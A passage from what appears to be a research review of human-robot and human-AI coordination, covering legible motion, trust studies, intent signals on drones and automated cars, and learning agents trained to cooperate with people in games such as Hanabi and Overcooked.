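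Experiments with real robots do not always find a benefit from legible motion. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised an arm that put colored shapes into holes of the same color. When participants thought the arm was about to fail, they could push it to the right place. Without correction, the arm would have succeeded in 75 percent of trials for half of the participants and in 25 percent for the rest. Its motion was legible, predictable or deliberately misleading. Each of the six combinations of success rate and motion type had ten participants, who each supervised 64 trials.

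The type of motion had no significant effect on how accurately people predicted whether the robot would succeed or fail. The researchers also found no evidence that legible motion led to earlier corrections. With the more capable robot, people stepped in after about 13.6 seconds when the motion was legible and 13.5 seconds when it was predictable. By then the arm had covered about 85 percent of its path, compared with about 95 percent for the less capable robot.

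People watched nearly the whole movement before acting, so an early clue to its goal was of little use to them. They also lost little by waiting, because they could still redirect the arm at the end. In half of the planned failures, the robot aimed at a spot close to the correct hole, so an observer who correctly read its general direction would have expected it to succeed. Each group had only ten people, and Wang and colleagues note that they could have missed a real effect.

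People in the tea task could use an early guess because they could start gathering ingredients while the robot was still reaching. People could also use one in Fisac and colleagues' sensor-jamming experiment, where a more revealing route helped them succeed. As with Ana at the railway station, a forecast is more useful when people lose more by waiting. This explanation fits the three experiments, but it was made after the fact. Because the experiments differ in many other ways, it needs a test that changes only how much people lose by waiting.

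Being able to tell early what a robot intends to do can also save people effort. In the experiments in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, people steered toward one of two nearby objects while a program inferred which one they wanted and helped them reach it. In a simulation with 20 people, the researchers paused the movement halfway and asked which object the program had inferred. People answered correctly 54 percent of the time when the program took the most efficient path, which is close to chance, 96 percent with moderately legible assistance, and 99 percent with highly legible assistance.

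Fifteen people then used a real arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 centimeters apart. Legible assistance reduced their control effort, measured by how strongly they moved the joystick, by 27 percent (p = .004). It also lengthened the average trial from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds, and every participant was slower. In the tea experiment, Dragan and colleagues had given all the movements the same duration, so the detour added no time. This arm had a speed limit, so the longer path took more time. The reduced effort may be worth an extra second to someone with a motor impairment but not to a worker on an assembly line.

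People rated the real arm's legible assistance 8.3 out of 10 for intuitiveness and its efficient assistance 5.1. In the simulation, participants rated the highly legible version more intuitive than the moderately legible one but no better to collaborate with, and some found it too assertive.

When a robot and a person pass each other in a hallway, the person may care less about the robot's destination than about which side it will pass on. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) compares motion that reveals the robot's goal with motion that reveals its passing side, including versions that adapt to the person's reactions. The researchers expected revealing the passing side to be more useful, and they measured usefulness partly by how much people accelerated and how regular their paths were. As the title indicates, the effect of legible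 motion depended on what the robot revealed and whether the person was distracted. Results from seated viewers paying full attention to a robot may therefore not apply to distracted people walking past one.

### Stated trust and reliance

The tea experiment compared different movements by a robot that always did its part of the job. *Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2021) separately varied how predictable a software agent was and how well it performed. Thirty people, mostly postgraduate students, played a game in which they shot down missiles falling on cities. The agent aimed the gun and the player fired it, but the player could take over the aiming at any time.

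The predictable agents consistently missed in one direction, such as above and to the right of the target, while the unpredictable ones missed in random directions. Each type had a reliable version, which hit about 70 percent of the missiles when playing alone, and an unreliable version, which hit about 30 percent. Every participant played first without an agent, then with each of these four agents and a perfect one. After each 90-second round with an agent, they rated the statement "I can trust the agent" from 1 to 11.

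With the reliable agents, predictability helped on every measure. Players destroyed 82 percent of the missiles with the predictable agent and 72 percent with the unpredictable one. They relied more on the predictable agent, spending 5.3 seconds per round correcting it, half the time they spent correcting the unpredictable one. They also reported a lower workload with it and rated their trust in it at 7.8 on average, compared with 6.3 for the unpredictable agent, a difference of 0.86 standard deviations (p = .001).

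Predictability made little difference when the agents were unreliable. Players destroyed 60 percent of the missiles with the predictable agent and 58 percent with the unpredictable one. Both were below the 64 percent they had achieved alone, even though they had more practice by then. They reported a slightly lower workload with the predictable agent (p = .047), but average trust was 2.2 for both. Predictable agents gained more trust only when they were reliable, although the paper's abstract reports the gain without this condition.

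The results suggest that players learned the direction of the predictable agent's errors and allowed for it. People alone destroyed 64 percent of the missiles and the agent alone about 70 percent, but together they destroyed 82 percent when the agent's errors were predictable. With the unpredictable agent, the pair did hardly better than the agent alone. However, the predictable agent may simply have been a little better. Daronnat and colleagues only tested for a significant difference between the agents' scores and found none, which does not prove that the agents were equally good.

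The longer players in this game spent aiming for themselves rather than relying on the agent, the less they said they trusted it (a correlation of −0.80). Much of this correlation comes from comparing very good agents with very bad ones, so it does not show that trust ratings track small changes in a player's reliance on one agent.

Some studies ask people how much they trust a robot without having them rely on it. In *Measuring transparency in intelligent robots*, Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues (2025) showed each of 322 online participants one of eight illustrated scenarios in which a robot heads for a charging station. The scenarios varied in how legible, predictable and well explained the robot's behavior was. Legibility and predictability both raised people's stated trust in the robot's performance, but predictability did not affect moral trust, which concerns qualities such as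 sincerity. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026) also asks viewers how much they trust a four-legged robot, after showing them short clips in which it signals its next action through body movement, lights, text or sound.

No meta-analysis seems to have combined these experiments, and one would be hard to do because they measure different outcomes. Angelopoulos and colleagues cite work that found no agreement on how to measure the transparency of a robot's behavior. To measure it, they developed a 26-item questionnaire with 1,223 participants. The table compares the main experiments.

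| Study | What the researchers varied | Sample | Coordination | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dragan and colleagues | Functional, predictable or legible reaching | 18, in person | Legible motion cut the time to infer the cup by 33% compared with predictable motion; total time did not differ significantly | Ratings for legible and predictable motion did not differ significantly; functional motion was lower |
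| Fisac and colleagues | Shortest route, or a route that reveals the rest of the plan | 14, in person | More successes with the revealing route | 12 of 14 preferred the revealing route |
| Daronnat and colleagues | Steady or random aiming errors, in reliable and unreliable agents | 30, in a laboratory | Reliable agents: 82% of missiles destroyed with steady errors, 72% with random ones. Unreliable agents: 60% and 58% | Reliable agents: 7.8 and 6.3 out of 11. Unreliable agents: 2.2 for both |
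| Wang and colleagues | Legible, predictable or misleading motion, in a more and a less capable robot | 60, in person | Motion had no significant effect on how accurately people corrected the robot | The main analysis covers corrections, not stated trust |
| Angelopoulos and colleagues | Legibility, predictability and explanation in an illustrated scenario | 322, online | Not measured | Legibility and predictability raised stated trust in performance |
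| *Legible Shared Autonomy* | Efficient or legible assistance from a robot arm | 15, in person | 27% less control effort, 12% more time | No trust rating; people left more of the work to the arm |

There is better evidence that readable behavior helps people coordinate with a machine than that it makes them trust it more. In three of the in-person experiments, people inferred a robot's goal sooner, succeeded more often or worked less hard, though each experiment had fewer than 20 participants. The clearest gain in trust comes from a computer game in which the agents' errors were predictable, rather than their movements. The large online study measured only what people said about a robot they had never met.

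### When the extra trust is warranted

A machine can be predictable and still be wrong, so the trust it gains is not always warranted. The tea experiment could not test this because the robot always chose the right cup and the participant's job was to follow its choice. If the robot took the wrong cup in one of every ten orders, people who read its motion sooner would also start gathering the wrong ingredients sooner. Participants in Kebüde and colleagues' video study had no reason to doubt the robot either, since the researchers told them that it was not trying to mislead them.

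In the missile game, one unreliable agent kept missing to the same side, and players trusted it no more than the agent that missed at random. But they could see every miss, which isn't always possible. If a robot brings a labeled cup to the right bed on time every day, a nurse watching it can predict its behavior perfectly, yet she may never learn that the cup sometimes contains the wrong pills. She could easily mistake its regularity for competence. The online study suggests that people do make this kind of inference. Legible and predictable behavior raised their trust in the robot's performance, even though a picture of a robot on its way to recharge shows little about how well it does its work.

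It is harder to say whether players were right to put more trust in the predictable version of the reliable agent. If trust means expecting the agent to aim well, the extra 1.5 points were unwarranted, because Daronnat and colleagues had tuned both versions to hit about 70 percent of the missiles alone. If it means expecting to do well with the agent's help, they were justified, because players destroyed more missiles with the predictable version. The study adopts Lee and See's definition, which concerns whether an agent will help someone achieve her goals and so fits the second meaning. The first meaning is more relevant to someone deciding whether to let the agent work alone.

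A better test of warranted reliance compares how often people let a machine continue when it is right and when it is wrong. The results of Wang and colleagues' study allow this comparison.

| Robot | Let it continue when it would have succeeded | Let it continue when it would have failed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| More capable | 90% | 3% | 87 points |
| Less capable | 98% | 11% | 87 points |

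People told good movements from bad ones equally well with both robots, but they corrected the more capable robot more often when it needed no help. The researchers had expected people to trust a capable robot too much and miss its mistakes. They suggest that people set high standards for a capable robot and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. Making a robot's motion legible did not significantly change how often people corrected it unnecessarily or missed its mistakes.

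Information about a machine's errors may improve people's judgment more than readable motion does. Daronnat and colleagues describe an earlier threat-assessment experiment in which telling people about an agent's errors helped them adjust their trust and perform better, although too much detail overloaded them.

A person who sees that a machine is wrong must also be able to correct it. The assistive arm in *Legible Shared Autonomy* combines the user's commands with its own. The user's commands normally count for 60 percent of the movement, but this can fall to 20 percent when the arm is confident about the user's goal and close to it. If the arm is confidently heading for the wrong box, legible motion lets the user see the mistake early, but the motion may also be harder to override. Pushing the joystick the other way should make the arm less confident and give the user back some control.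 *Legible Shared Autonomy* does not test how quickly this happens, and it acknowledges that legible assistance could make a confident mistake harder to ignore.

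## Lights, displays and words that announce intent

Only the assistive arm's motion showed which box it had chosen. Its designers could have added a lamp that lit up the box or a speaker that named it. These signals are explicit because their only purpose is to inform the partner. An implicit signal is part of the action itself, as when a car slows before a crosswalk and a pedestrian concludes that it will let her cross. Legible motion, defined earlier, is also implicit, even when a planner bends the path to make the goal clearer.

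A robot that has stopped to calculate its next movement looks the same as an idle one. Takayama, Dooley and Ju (2011), in *Expressing Thought*, report that even robotics researchers sometimes confuse the two and have narrowly avoided being hit by an arm that suddenly started moving.

### What a signal costs the partner

In 2004, Klein and colleagues set ten challenges for designers, the fifth of which is to make an agent's status and intentions obvious to its teammates. This contradicts the common advice that good automation should hardly be noticeable. They give the example of an aircraft with ice on its wings. The automation can compensate for the uneven lift without alerting the crew until it nears the limit of what it can correct. The pilots may then take over too late or unprepared, and have trouble controlling the aircraft.

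Klein and colleagues' tenth challenge is that every member of a team must help keep the effort of coordination down. Giving and noticing signals takes time and energy, so an agent that makes everything obvious fails this challenge. For the icy wing, one compromise is an alarm that sounds when the automation passes some threshold, but according to Klein and colleagues, fixed thresholds usually trigger the alarm too early, which interrupts the crew for nothing, or too late.

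Displaying something also doesn't guarantee that anyone has seen it. During an Army exercise that Klein and colleagues observed, a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander couldn't tell whether one of his staff members had noticed it, so he called to check.

Different signals make different demands on the person who has to read them.

| Signal | What the partner has to do | Where it tends to fail |
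|---|---|---|
| Light on the machine | Look at the machine and know what the light means | The machine's body hides it from some angles |
| Path projected on the floor | Look at the floor ahead of the machine | Bright light or people's feet obscure it |
| Tone or spoken announcement | Listen, but not look | It also interrupts people it does not concern |
| Written text | Look, read and know the language | Reading takes focused attention |
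| The movement itself | Watch long enough to judge how it is changing | Several goals may fit, and small changes go unnoticed |

How much a signal distracts people also depends on how many machines use it. Suppose a warehouse robot turns twice a minute and announces each turn in two seconds of speech. A worker nearby hears 4 seconds of announcements a minute from one robot and 40 seconds from ten, if none overlap, although most of the turns don't concern her. Turn lights on the same ten robots don't distract her until she looks at one, but a light won't warn her if she is facing the other way.

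### Robots that move like cartoon characters

Animators prepare an audience for a character's action by showing signs of it beforehand, as when a character looks at a piece of cheese before snatching it. Takayama, Dooley and Ju tested this technique, called anticipation, on an animated version of a real two-armed robot. Dooley, a professional animator at Pixar, made clips of the robot trying to open a door, deliver a drink, usher someone into a room and get help plugging itself in. In some clips the robot showed forethought, for instance by looking around the door handle and scratching its head.

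The 273 online viewers watched each clip up to the moment before the main action and wrote down what they thought the robot was trying to do. Forethought did not significantly improve their answers (p = .37). The task mattered much more, with 84 percent of descriptions right for the door clip and only 29 percent for the ushering clip. The scoring was crude, because an answer about the usher counted as right only if it contained "direct" or "greet". An answer that the robot was showing a visitor the way would have been marked wrong.

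Forethought did make viewers surer of their answers. They rated their sureness 5.69 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.20 without it. They also found the robot more appealing and more approachable. The test of sureness seems to treat about 1,070 answers as if each came from a different person, so the evidence is weaker than the published p-value (below .0001) suggests. If the effect is real, it has a drawback as well as a benefit, because a bystander who becomes more confident but no better at predicting what the robot will do has more reason to step close to it.

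The animators also had the robot react to the result, looking pleased when it succeeded and disappointed when it failed. Viewers rated the reacting robot 4.72 for competence and intelligence, and the one that didn't react 3.86, although both succeeded equally often.

Drones have no head or arms to gesture with, so Szafir, Mutlu and Fong (2014), in *Communication of Intent in Assistive Free Flyers*, changed how they fly. They combined three techniques:

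- arcing, which replaces a straight path with a curve
- easing, which makes the drone speed up and slow down gradually
- anticipation, which makes it first fly a short way in the opposite direction

Eighty-five people watched videos of a simulated drone and paused each one as soon as they thought they knew where it was going. Each person saw one of eight combinations of movement changes, including one with no changes. None of the changes significantly improved accuracy for any single maneuver. Easing improved overall performance on a score that rewarded correct and early answers (p = .009), and anticipation reduced it (p < .001). Anticipation was meant to let viewers answer sooner, but Szafir and colleagues think that flying backward first made the movement longer and delayed their answers.

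In a second experiment, 24 people sat in a room while a real drone flew around them scanning codes. The drone made two flights, one using the techniques that had scored best in the videos and one using none. Participants believed that a different human operator flew each one. They preferred the "operator" of the flight that used the techniques (p = .001), found that flight more natural (p = .032) and felt safer near the drone during it (p = .033). The researchers did not test whether people could predict where the drone would go next.

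Szafir and colleagues suggested lights as another way to show intent. Szafir, Mutlu and Fong later tested several designs for signaling direction on two commercial drones, asking people to predict the drones' intent (*Communicating Directionality in Flying Robots*, 2015). Three of the designs significantly improved both the speed and the accuracy of predictions compared with no signal. In the earlier videos, no flight style had significantly improved both for any single maneuver. The designs also differed in precision, range of application and usability. Participants were presumably already watching the drone because their job was to predict it, whereas a worker with another task would first have to notice the signal.

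*Animation Techniques in Human-Robot Interaction User Studies* (2018), a review of 27 articles, concludes that animation techniques improve people's impressions of robots and help them understand what a robot intends to do. The three animation experiments described here support the claim about impressions much better than the one about understanding.

### Cars without drivers

Automated cars raise the same choice on public roads, where the people they interact with are untrained strangers. Around 2015, several manufacturers introduced concept cars with displays for people outside the car. Researchers call these displays external human-machine interfaces. The designs include strips of lights, written messages, projections on the road, a smile and googly eyes. By mid-2019, one survey of the literature had counted 70 concepts.

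The usual argument for these displays, described in *External human–machine interfaces* (de Winter and Dodou, 2022), is that drivers and pedestrians settle who goes first through eye contact and gestures, so a car without an attentive driver would need a substitute.

To see how much people use such signals, Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2020), in *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*, observed 701 encounters between pedestrians and vehicles at six crossing places in Leeds, Athens and Munich. No vehicle honked and two flashed their lights. Drivers gestured in 19 (4 percent) of the 475 encounters for which the observers had a record of the driver's hands. About 6 percent of pedestrians gestured, while 89 percent looked toward the approaching vehicle. The researchers questioned some of the pedestrians afterward, and about half of those in Leeds and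 Athens said they had used no information from the driver. They had relied more on cues such as the vehicle's speed and distance.

These counts leave out eye contact, the cue that displays are most often meant to replace. Lee and colleagues had planned to record it but dropped it after a pilot study because observers could not be certain when it happened. In the questionnaire, 27 percent of pedestrians said they had used eye contact to show that they meant to cross. The speed limit at the sites was around 50 kilometers per hour, and Lee and colleagues expect explicit signals to be more common on slower roads and in deadlocks, when each side is waiting for the other to move.

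In *The Case for Implicit External Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles*, Moore, Currano and colleagues (2019) sent a car with a hidden driver and no display through everyday traffic. Some pedestrians were surprised and others noticed nothing unusual, but all of them crossed in front of it. Moore and colleagues conclude that the car's motion may be enough in routine encounters, which are also where motion is easiest to read. They did not compare it with a car that had a display, so their result can't show whether a display would have helped people cross sooner or feel safer.

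A car's position in its lane can indicate whether it will yield. Yang and colleagues connected a driving simulator to a pedestrian simulator and found that drivers moved sideways toward pedestrians when yielding and away from them when not yielding. An automated car could copy this, but such movements only work if people notice them. When Mohammad and colleagues made simulated cars brake briefly to signal their intentions to overtaking drivers, they found no effect on the gaps the drivers accepted or on how fast they responded.

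*Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions*, by Lee and Domeyer, summarizes 15 studies from 2024 and 2025, including Yang's and Mohammad's experiments. Other results in the collection suggest that the absence of a driver may matter little to pedestrians and cyclists. When Harkin and colleagues had a seemingly driverless car turn at an intersection, only 18.7 percent of the pedestrians and cyclists identified it as automated. In another study with a hidden driver, 30 percent of cyclists noticed without prompting that nobody seemed to be driving, and 98 percent noticed when prompted. Experiments that tell people in advance that a car is automated may therefore exaggerate how much people want an explanation from it.

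De Winter and Dodou also give reasons to want displays even if people manage without them. Unclear motion contributes to many collisions between vehicles and pedestrians today, so current practice is a low standard. An automated car's software may also decide to stop well before the car starts to slow down, and a display could show that decision at once. In a virtual-reality experiment by De Clercq and colleagues, participants held down a button whenever they felt safe to cross. Their sense of safety matched what the car was about to do more closely with every display tested than with no display.

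Most such experiments involve one pedestrian and one car, with little else to look at. Cefkin and colleagues found that pedestrians in real traffic often did not notice the display. Shutko and colleagues found that people glanced at the car no more often when it had a display.

The benefit of a display also depends on who sees it and when. In an online survey with pictures, Brill and colleagues found that displays made pedestrians more willing to cross, while cyclists only felt more secure. Gwak and colleagues tested displays on automated trucks merging onto a motorway. A display that came on where the merging lane began made the truck harder to avoid and led drivers to change lanes abruptly. When it came on 300 meters earlier, drivers found the truck easier to avoid, with no loss of safety. Lee and Domeyer consider the need for displays still unclear after a decade of such research.

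### When the signal and the motion disagree

In an experiment by Lau and colleagues, people in virtual-reality headsets decided when to cross in front of automated vehicles that had no display, a display showing only that the vehicle was automated, or a display that also showed when it was yielding. People started crossing earliest and reported the most trust with the yielding display. But when that display appeared on a vehicle that did not yield, 3 of 31 people crossed unsafely, compared with none in the other two conditions. With so few people, the true rate could be between about 2 and 26 percent. Some risk of this kind is hard to avoid, because pedestrians who rely on the signal to start crossing before they can see the car slow down may also start when the signal is wrong.

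Experience with a display can make this worse. De Winter and Dodou describe an experiment in which Kaleefathullah and colleagues had pedestrians in a virtual environment meet automated cars whose light strips signaled that they would stop. At the 19th encounter, the strip lit up but the car did not stop. Many pedestrians stepped into the road, and the virtual car hit some of them.

The rule Ana used to decide when to act on a forecast of Ben's exit also applies here. Suppose a pedestrian gains 1 point from the few seconds she saves by crossing on the light alone, loses 10,000 points if she is hit, and gets 0 for waiting. She should then go only if the light is right more than 99.99 percent of the time. Even if it has been right 18 times out of 18, a standard estimate for an unbroken record, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, gives a 95 percent chance that it will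 be right again. She would need to see about 10,000 correct signals in a row before her own experience justified relying on the light. A pedestrian does not have that much data, though a manufacturer might. She can protect herself by waiting until the car visibly slows, but she then loses most of the time the light could have saved her.

A display can also mislead when it is accurate. Kaleefathullah and colleagues point out that a car may fail to detect one pedestrian and stop for another farther down the road. The light correctly signals a stop, but the nearer pedestrian takes it to mean the car will stop before it reaches her. Written messages can also be misread. Participants in one study could not always tell whether "GO" was an instruction to them or a description of what the car would do. An instruction such as "WALK" may also send someone into the path of a different car.

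The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issued guidance on these displays in 2018 and 2025. According to Lee and Domeyer, ISO recommends that any display be coordinated with the vehicle's motion, give no advice to road users and use at most three messages. ISO takes no position on whether vehicles need displays. Limiting the number of messages fits Klein and colleagues' tenth challenge. The rule against advice has a drawback because, as de Winter and Dodou note, people understand "WALK" and "DON'T WALK" quickly and with relatively little confusion, but have to learn what an abstract pattern of lights means.

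The displays that De Clercq and colleagues tested included a brake light on the front of the car. If the brakes switch on such a light, it comes on only once the car has started braking. It would give pedestrians less warning than a light that shows the car's plans, and it could still mislead them if the car braked and then sped up again. But pedestrians who trusted it would be relying on something the car was already doing.

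## Machines that predict people

A brake light on the front of a car helps a pedestrian predict what the car will do, but the car also has to predict what the pedestrian will do, because it may need to start braking before she steps off the curb. Two of the ten challenges that Klein and colleagues set in 2004 concern an agent's ability to predict people, which interpredictability also requires. The second challenge is for an agent to model its partners' intentions and actions well enough to tell, for example, whether they are having trouble, have reached an impasse or are proceeding as usual. The sixth is for it to observe and interpret signals of what its partners are doing and intend, ideally including the meaning of a pause or a quicker pace.

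Klein and colleagues thought that the machines of 2004 could do little to predict people. Some programs cooperated with each other using formal models of shared intentions, but few designers tried to make a machine read its operator's signals with much understanding. Without that ability, a machine could not tell how its operator was approaching the task, let alone what she knew or wanted. Charles Billings and David Woods argued that human-agent teams will always be difficult to design because people are so much better at coordinating than machines.

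### Conventions that only a copy knows

Many researchers now train agents through reinforcement learning, so what an agent learns about partners depends on whom it practices with. The most convenient partner is a copy of itself. Training with copies, called self-play, has produced programs that beat experts at chess, Go and poker, but often produces poor teammates.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game. Two strangers each pull one of ten identical levers without communicating. They earn 1 point if they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise. Self-play finds a solution in four steps.

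1. The agent starts by pulling each lever 10 percent of the time.
2. By chance, it begins to pull one lever slightly more often, say 12 percent of the time.
3. Its partner is a copy, so it also pulls that lever 12 percent of the time. Pulling it now earns 0.12 points on average, compared with about 0.098 for any other lever.
4. The agent shifts toward the better lever, which makes that lever better still, until both copies always pull it.

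The agent now scores 1 point every time it plays with itself. Another agent that learns separately also settles on one lever, but there is only a one-in-ten chance that both settle on the same one. If they don't, they score nothing when they play together. A person who meets either agent can't predict its lever, because chance determined it.

The same thing happens in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. They use a limited supply of hints about color or number to help each other play cards in the right order. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) mentions agents that learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable. Hu and colleagues found a pair in which one agent used a color hint to mean "discard your first card" and the other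 took it to mean "play your second card." According to *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), learning agents from separate training runs scored only slightly above zero out of 25 when paired.

Agents that learn Go by self-play also face opponents they didn't train with, but in a competitive game an opponent's mistakes help them. Carroll and colleagues compare two small games. In the competitive one, the agent expects 3 points from its best move and gets 7 if its opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative one, the agent makes the move that earns 8 points if its partner chooses well, but it gets 1 point, the worst possible result, if its partner makes a mistake.

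### A cooking game with people

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked to study coordination. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it. Each delivery earns the team 20 points. The cooks can block each other's way, and in one of the five kitchens neither can serve a soup without the other's help.

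The researchers recorded pairs of people playing and kept between 12 and 17 games for each kitchen. They split the records in half and trained a program on each half to copy what people did in each situation, a method called behavioral cloning. One program served as a practice partner, and the other, the "proxy human," stood in for a person in the tests.

Of the three main kinds of agent, one learned by self-play, one learned in a group of three agents that practiced with each other, and one practiced with a program that simply copied people. The first two did very well with their usual partners, but with the proxy human they struggled to do even as well as the program that copied people. The third did much better with the proxy human, though not as well as an agent that had practiced with the proxy human itself.

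Sixty people recruited online then played all five kitchens, each with one kind of agent. The agent trained with a model of people scored highest in three kitchens and was about level with the best of the others in the remaining two. Overall, it did significantly better than the self-play agent (p = .01) and the group-trained one (p < .01). These results exclude 41 games in which people did nothing, stopped early or did not try to cooperate. With those games included, the advantage over self-play fell just short of significance (p = .06). The analysis also seems to count each person's games as if different people had played them, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

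The advantage was smaller with real people than with the proxy human. Carroll and colleagues suggest this is because people learn an agent's habits during a game. In the smallest kitchen, the self-play agent always took the same route to deliver a soup, even when a person was standing in the way, and people learned to keep clear. The proxy human could not learn, so the agent's rigidity kept causing problems. Tests with simulated partners can therefore underrate an inflexible agent whose habits are easy to learn.

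The agents also differed in how they shared the kitchen. In one kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only the top pot. It would wait there for a person to collect the soup while the person was filling the other pot. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it usually kept moving in one direction, bumping into people until they gave way. The agent trained with a model of people used both pots and sometimes moved in whichever direction the person chose.

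A model of the partner must also be accurate. Carroll and colleagues tested a planning program that calculated its moves from the same model of people. It did well when its partner matched the model exactly, but it often got stuck in a loop with the proxy human, which behaved slightly differently. The loops occurred partly because the researchers had made both players deterministic to keep the calculation manageable.

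### Removing arbitrary choices

Recording people takes time and money, so Hu and colleagues tried to prevent arbitrary conventions without any human data. Their method, Other-Play, uses the symmetries of a game, which are the ways of relabeling it that leave its rules and payoffs unchanged. Examples are swapping two identical levers in the lever game and swapping two colors in Hanabi.

During training, the agent still plays with a copy of itself, but in each game the labels are shuffled separately for each player. If one copy always pulls "lever 4," its partner's "lever 4" may be any of the ten. The agent therefore looks for the strategy π that maximizes

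average over φ of *J*(π₁, φ(π₂))

where π₁ and π₂ are the parts of the strategy that the two players follow, φ is a random relabeling, and *J* is the score they earn together.

Suppose one of the ten levers is worth 0.9 points instead of 1. Self-play never settles on it, because two copies of an agent score more by both pulling the same 1-point lever. With Other-Play, an agent that picks a 1-point lever has a partner who may pull any of the nine, so it scores 0.11 points on average. Relabeling cannot swap the 0.9-point lever with another, because no other lever has the same value, so both players can find it. Separately trained Other-Play agents all choose that lever and score 0.9.

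The table shows results from Hanabi, where the researchers trained 12 agents by each method. Some agents also had to predict whether each of their own cards was playable.

| Training method | Average score with a copy of itself | Average score with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
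| Self-play, Other-Play and the extra task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

An agent's scores with a copy of itself are almost no guide to how it will do with a stranger. Its scores with separately trained agents are more informative but can still be misleading. When 20 members of a board game club played one game with each of two agents, they averaged 15.75 points with the best Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with separately trained agents of its own kind. Agents that learn by the same method can share habits that people don't have.

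Other-Play won 15 of the 20 same-deck comparisons, tied two and lost three (p = .004). Its score of 15.75 is still modest. Hu and colleagues note that an earlier hand-written program designed to play well with people averaged about 15. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) gives an average of 17 for pairs of people on a Hanabi website and reports that people still considered rule-based programs better teammates than learned ones.

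Other-Play removes only the conventions that depend on known symmetries. One of Hu and colleagues' agents learned to use a hint of any color to mean "play your fifth card," a convention that survives any shuffling of the colors. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, show that Other-Play can also leave several strategies tied for best that don't work with each other, so two agents may pick different ones. Treutlein and colleagues add a tie-breaking rule but point out that the method was supposed to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking.

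People use labels to coordinate. Two strangers facing ten levers numbered 1 to 10 might both try number 1, a focal point that Other-Play would ignore.

### Practicing with varied partners

Another remedy is to keep the arbitrary conventions but expose the agent to many of them. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) presents a two-stage version called Fictitious Co-Play.

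1. The researchers train 32 agents separately by self-play, so that the agents develop different conventions. They save each agent at the start of training, halfway and at the end, which gives them beginners, average players and experts.
2. They train a new agent with all 96 of these partners. The partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

Practicing with beginners more than doubled the new agent's score. In tests in a version of Overcooked, the agent and a program that copied people delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 for an agent that had practiced only with fully trained partners. Increasing the number of separately trained agents from 4 to 32 raised the average from 8.4 to 10.6, and increasing it further to 128 added almost nothing.

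Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people each play 20 one-minute games with different agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with any other agent, including one trained with a model of people (p < .001). That model was probably weak, though, because it was built from half of only five recorded games per kitchen. People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent, but only narrowly over the agent trained with a model of people (p = .047).

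The results with real people largely matched those with simulated people. Real people clearly preferred the agent trained with a model of people to one trained in a group of learning agents (p = .003), although their teams delivered about as many soups with either agent.

A varied population of practice partners can still lack preferences that people have. In an example from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), a person dislikes onions and makes only tomato soup. The Fictitious Co-Play agent adds onions anyway, which makes a mixed soup worth nothing. Its practice partners differed in skill and conventions, but all had learned to maximize the same score.

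*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports that 25 people playing in the ring-shaped kitchen followed several different conventions. An agent trained on deliberately different conventions did better with these players than an expert human partner did, though the difference was only just significant (p = .045).

### Changing the kitchen as well

All these cooking agents learned to work in particular kitchens. Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that self-play might produce more general habits if one agent had to work in many kitchens. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ kitchens.

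They first used a game in which two agents must go to different squares. If the squares never move, one self-play pair may learn that red goes up and blue goes down, while another learns the opposite. If the squares and starting positions change every time, such a rule is useless. Agents trained on changing layouts scored 0.931 with separately trained partners on a layout they had never seen, where perfect coordination would have scored 0.955. In Overcooked, people scored higher with this kind of agent than with agents trained on a population of partners, and they rated it the best partner.

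But changing the layout doesn't always remove arbitrary conventions. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested Jha and colleagues' method in a game where both agents must go to the same one of two places. The agents handled new locations well but did worse with new partners. This game is closer to the lever game, since a pair can settle on an arbitrary choice wherever the places are.

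Zhang, Liang and colleagues therefore varied both the partners and the kitchens. They also gave the agent a second task, predicting what the kitchen would look like a moment later. Doing this well requires predicting the partner's next move, because that move changes the kitchen. Agents without this task did clearly worse with separately trained partners, but the researchers did not repeat the comparison with people.

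The researchers had 73 people play with the full version of the new agent and five rival agents. Teams scored highest with the new agent, and people rated it as more adaptive, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way. The agent predicted people's movements better than chance, and its forecasts were more accurate in games with higher scores. The researchers take this to mean that skilled players are easier to predict, but accurate forecasts may also have helped the team score.

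The agent also estimated its partner's skill and acted on the estimate. In one situation, one pot held two onions and a nearer pot held one. With an expert partner, the agent usually dropped its onion in the nearer pot and relied on the partner to add the last one. With a beginner, it tended to fill the other pot, so that at least one soup started to cook. Its estimates of people's skill only loosely matched the experience they reported, and it seems to represent a partner's general level rather than specific intentions.

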